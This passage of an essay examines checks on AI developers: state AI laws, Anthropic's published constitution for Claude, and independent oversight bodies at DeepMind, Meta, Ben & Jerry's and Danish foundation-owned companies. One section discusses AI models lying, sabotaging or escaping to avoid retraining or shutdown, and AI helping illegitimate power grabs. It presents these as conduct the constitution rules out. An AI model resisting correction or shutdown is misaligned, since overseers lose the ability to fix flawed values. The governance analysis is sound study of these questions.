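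New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped this ban when it amended the law to resemble California's. Congress could override both laws, and the Trump administration has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers harmful. It is unconfirmed whether a court has ruled on either law.

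The laws turn part of a revisable commitment into a duty that the company cannot cancel. A developer must keep publishing a framework, and an outside enforcer can take it to court if it ignores what it published.

But the developer still writes most of the framework. As long as the framework covers the required subjects, the developer can raise a danger threshold, weaken a safeguard or drop a promise to pause. Under the California law, it could change a rule one day, release a model the next and publish its reasons four weeks later. The $1 million fine is also small. In the earlier example of a race, each week of earlier release was worth $10 million to Tern, so the company would earn back the fine in about 17 hours. Bad publicity and the threat of further lawsuits would probably worry Tern more.

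Anthropic also describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. The legal duty to follow a published framework therefore clearly applies to the compliance document, but may not apply to every promise in the better-known scaling policy. An attorney general might argue that the two should be read together, or that a false statement about either is unlawful.

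Amodei's proposals for legislation include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These evaluators could check a company's account of its own tests, and a company could not remove a legal speed limit by rewriting its policy.

### Whether Claude can restrain Anthropic

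Anthropic has also written rules for the model itself. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the values and character the company tries to give the model through training. Claude is supposed to trust Anthropic more than it trusts customers, but not to obey it blindly. If Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, Claude can refuse. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

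Anthropic's constitution notes that people who wanted to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, that obstacle may disappear. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a power grab, as a conscientious soldier or official might. The argument also applies to AI companies. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff, but a walkout would be less of a threat to a company whose models do most of the work.

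However, in the constitution Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it thinks wrong. It should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to stop Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to fix the mistake.

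So if Claude refused an order that Anthropic's leaders were determined to carry out, they could retrain it and rewrite the constitution to match, just as Tern could retrain its AI reviewer. This would take them some time and effort, but Claude's refusal would not stop them.

Claude's refusal may still matter in less extreme cases. A single executive who wanted its help with something illegitimate might need engineers to retrain it, and they could object or tell the board. This makes the constitution a better check on individuals inside Anthropic than on the company as a whole. Anthropic recommends stronger controls for the industry, so that even a chief executive could not easily get round the rules on using the most capable models, but it has not promised to meet that standard alone.

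Secret retraining would be the hardest change for outsiders to detect, because they can read the published constitution but cannot easily tell whether Anthropic still trains Claude to follow it. Under version 3.4, once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for training that conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic would own those records. If an independent body could inspect them and publish its findings, Anthropic's leaders could still train Claude to obey them, but doing so secretly would be much harder.

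## Independent bodies that owners set up at DeepMind, Meta, Ben &amp; Jerry's and foundation-owned firms

Anthropic's Trust is three years old, and OpenAI's agreement with California is one year old. No one has yet openly tried to remove either. Owners of other companies accepted independent bodies earlier, and some of those bodies have since angered an owner enough to show how well they were protected.

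### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for limits on what Google could do. 9to5Google, drawing on reporting by the magazine 1843, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build. This account relies on one unnamed person who knew about the deal. DeepMind declined to name the board's members, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

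This veto was strong on paper, but it would take effect only once someone decided that DeepMind had built artificial general intelligence, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Google also owned the company, paid its staff and supplied its computers, so if the ethics board had blocked access to a system, Google could have stopped funding the people who understood it.

DeepMind's managers apparently thought the contract was not enough, because they spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use. They feared letting one company control such powerful technology. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that Google ended the negotiations. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made a separation much harder.

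DeepMind's founders had their best chance to demand independence before they sold the company. In England after 1688, Parliament could keep attaching conditions because the king had to keep asking it for money. DeepMind's founders lacked that leverage after the sale because they were the ones who had to keep asking their owner for money.

A 2026 commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, calls DeepMind's sale to Google a cautionary tale. It reports that Google has agreed to let the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, although DeepMind co-founder Hassabis had sold the company on the condition that something like this would not happen. There is no public sign that the ethics board considered the military deal. It is unconfirmed whether the 2014 contract is still in force, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke it because they have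 never read it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board of outside experts to review decisions about what people may post. The board began hearing cases in 2020. Meta must follow the board's decisions to restore or remove particular posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject. Existing members choose new ones, trustees confirm them, and the board's charter can change only if Meta and the trustees both agree.

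Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already contributed. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, one of the board's chairs, announced that new money would keep the board running through 2028. The new contribution is $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta had promised in 2024 to provide at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), and at that rate $13 million would last about five months. *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), techyes' summary of a report by the newsletter Platformer, adds that Meta had already cut the board's funding in 2026, reportedly planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might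 stop paying after that.

The trust therefore protects only the money Meta has already paid. Meta can let that money run out, which would close the board without abolishing it. An endowment would have been safer. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, $750 million would pay for a $30 million budget indefinitely, without more money from Meta.

The board has had some influence on policy even without binding power. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by December 2025. MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025. This figure is hard to interpret because a request to explain a rule more clearly counts as much as a request to change one that makes money. The board may also avoid recommendations that it expects Meta to refuse.

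In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened several rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta's approach but could not reverse the changes, because its decisions are binding only on individual posts and it can only advise on the rules that apply to billions of them. A single post rarely matters much to Meta, whereas a single release can be an AI company's most important decision of the year. A veto over individual cases would therefore restrain an AI developer much more than it restrains Meta.

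### The promise to Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on political and social causes. In 2000 they sold it to the consumer goods company Unilever for $326 million, according to Just Food. Unilever agreed that an independent board would look after the company's social mission and brand.

*Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), a court filing, includes the Ben & Jerry's merger agreement, which provided for a board of 11. Seven were independent directors who would choose their own successors, an outside investment group chose two, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive had the last seat. As the only shareholder, Unilever had to elect the people each group selected. It could not remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

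The board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing ingredients, approving an advertisement or licensing the brand name if most directors reasonably thought this would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, had the final say on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

Both sides apparently expected this to last. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed by the charitable Ben & Jerry’s Foundation and the company's independent directors, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the sale: “It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock.” The brief credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients. These are one side's claims, but the board did operate for more than two decades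 before the conflict became serious.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could continue the sales. The independent directors sued in July. Just Food reported that a judge refused to block the deal in August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December, and Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority.

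The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza and, later, criticism of President Trump. They also accused it of forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Their brief alleges that a Unilever executive told him to fix his board, adding, “I will get rid of them or fire you if they don’t change.” Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

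### How the independent directors lost their seats

Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, on December 6, 2025. Between December 12 and 15, according to the directors' brief, Magnum adopted new rules on who could sit on the Ben & Jerry's board. One limited directors to nine years, including years already served. Another required them to sign a new code of conduct, which the directors said would give Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

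The term limit disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had left by late January. The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

Magnum says it removed nobody. *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (ConfectioneryNews, 2026) reports that the company maintains the directors became “ineligible” and that it acted within its contractual rights. The directors answer that a rule that forces them off the board is a removal. The merger agreement contains no term limit and forbids removal without the directors' written request, which supports their case. But it also required every director to follow Unilever's code of conduct and barred “ineligible” directors, so Magnum can argue that the directors never had full control over the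 board's membership.

On August 21, 2026, federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors' powers “do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s” (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and may sue on their own behalf over payments that Unilever promised in the 2022 settlement (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*).

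The ruling exposed a weakness that had existed since 2000. Unilever made its promises to Ben & Jerry's and then bought it, so Unilever owned the company that could enforce them. This is close to Hobbes's case of someone bound only to himself. The independent directors wanted to enforce the agreement, but it did not give them a general right to do so. The founders could have made every director a party to the contract, or given an outside charity the right to enforce each clause.

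The charitable foundation's funding had a similar weakness. Under the merger agreement, Ben & Jerry's had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for prices and sales, and the independent board decided how much of it went to the foundation. After ten years, these payments would continue only while Unilever found the foundation's work "reasonably acceptable". The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. In 2025 Unilever ordered an audit, which found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026). The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing and that it has never received the report. The parent company cut off the money, and in July 2026 it evicted the foundation's three employees from their office.

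*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reports that the court has let the foundation join the directors' case. The foundation will suspend operations on December 31, 2026, unless it wins a favourable ruling. But *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that the foundation expects the case to continue into 2027. It may therefore have to close before the court rules, even if it is right about the contract.

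Ben & Jerry's has an independent board again, at least in name. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the company appointed three directors in August with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen considers the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson says they follow the merger agreement. Even if the new directors are excellent, knowing how their predecessors lost their seats may make them less independent.

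Customers have not obviously punished Ben & Jerry's owner, Magnum. In December 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reported that Magnum put the brand's growth at 9% for the year so far, with revenue above $1 billion. New products may explain much of this, and a brand can lose its reputation slowly. Still, Ben & Jerry's had sold its politics along with its ice cream for decades, so its customers should have been more likely than any other company's to make removing a check expensive.

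van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a law journal article from the spring before the separation, judged that the independent board's membership had protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises had. That was a reasonable reading of the first 25 years. But the board's membership depended on a contractual promise too, and the owner changed the membership within days of the separation.

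### Foundations that own companies

A founder who wants a company to keep its purpose can also give its voting shares to a foundation, a legal body with no owners or members, as many founders in Denmark have done. Neither the founder nor the heirs can take the shares back. The foundation's board can use the shares to elect the company's directors, and it spends the dividends on purposes such as scientific research.

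The drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg both have owners of this kind. Each company has two classes of shares, and its foundation holds the class with more votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the economic stake and 77% of the votes, and the Carlsberg Foundation's figures are similar. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board from its own members, so the brewery's managers have no say in who oversees them.

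A foundation's board normally needs a public authority's consent to change the founding rules. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's rules required it to own at least 51% of the brewery's shares, which limited how many new shares Carlsberg could sell. That year the rules changed, and the foundation had to keep 51% of the votes but only 25% of the capital. In 2008, Carlsberg sold shares to help pay for part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, which reduced the foundation's economic stake but left it in control.

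A foundation can also act quickly. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, its foundation wanted to change the company's board faster and more thoroughly than the chair would accept. The chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave. Less than a month later, the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. Employees had little reason to revolt the way OpenAI's employees did in 2023, because the foundation wanted a more competitive company. A foundation that wanted to withdraw a profitable drug might have met much more resistance.

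### How long foundation-owned companies last

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research on foundation-owned companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those that had other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their stakes for longer, and their companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite figures from Thomsen's research group that put the chance of surviving 40 years at about 60% for foundation-owned companies and about 10% for others.

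The gap is large, but ownership may explain only part of it. Founders seldom set up a foundation to own a company that is about to fail, while many ordinary companies close within a few years of opening. Lasting foundations are also the easiest to find and study. Suppose 100 founders give their companies to foundations, 40 of the companies fail within ten years, and another 15 fail over the next thirty. Researchers who follow all 100 will find that 45% survive for 40 years. Those who start with the 60 companies still operating in year ten will find that 75% reach year 40. Comparing companies of the same age and size reduces this problem but cannot show how a particular company would have done under another owner.

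Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well financially as others. Many economists would have expected them to do worse, since a foundation's board members don't get rich if the company prospers. The finding weakens the argument that a company is bound to fall behind if the people who control it have no financial stake in it.

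*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies tended to perform better when their foundation's governance was more separate from the company's management. The study cannot prove that separation caused the difference, because a foundation may find it easier to keep its distance from a company that is already successful. But the finding casts some doubt on OpenAI's reason for giving its Foundation and its business mostly the same directors.

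These studies measure survival and profit, which are little evidence of restraint. A foundation could own a brewery for a century without once stopping it from selling something harmful. The research is good evidence that a nonprofit can control a large company for a long time without ruining it, but not that the nonprofit will make the company give up profit when it should.

### Appointment, amendment, money and enforcement

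| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can change its rules | Who pays | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Undisclosed | Presumably Google and DeepMind, which Google owns | Presumably Google | Presumably DeepMind |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Existing members, with the trustees' approval | Meta and the trustees together | Meta, through a trust | No known public enforcer |
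| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Its own directors until 2025, now disputed | The owner has rewritten the bylaws, and the directors dispute its right to do so | The owner | The directors, but only on some points |
| A Danish industrial foundation | Its own board or an outside body | Its board, with a public authority's consent | Its company, through dividends | A public authority |

Ben & Jerry's independent directors chose their own successors, and the owner had promised not to remove them. These protections failed because the owner could rewrite the bylaws and the directors had only a limited right to sue. The right to choose a body's members offers little protection if someone else can decide who qualifies. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, so their independence depends partly on the rules for eligibility as well as removal.

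A Danish foundation is better protected on all four features, mainly because it owns the shares that control the company. The company cannot rewrite the foundation's rules, and the foundation can use its dividends to pay for its own staff and lawyers. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to this than Anthropic's Trust, because it owns a large part of OpenAI. But shares that pay no dividends provide income only if the owner sells some of them.

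Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and they also differ in country, industry and purpose. The two bodies that lost most of their influence were at DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's, both of which had been bought by much larger companies. In each case, the buyer controlled the money and could wait. An AI developer that sells itself, or comes to depend on one large investor, should expect the same pressure on its own checks, even if the buyer makes generous promises at the sale.

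Some of these lessons transfer poorly because AI companies move faster. Meta's Oversight Board normally has up to 90 days to decide a case, and if it finds a mistake, Meta can put the post back. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Lawsuits take even longer. The case over the Ben & Jerry's board has already lasted two years, and an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

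The need for capital is probably the larger difference. Many foundation-owned companies can fund their growth from profits, while Anthropic has promised to spend enormous sums on computing power. Even a foundation that controlled every vote at an AI developer might approve a release it disliked if the company needed the revenue to pay its bills.
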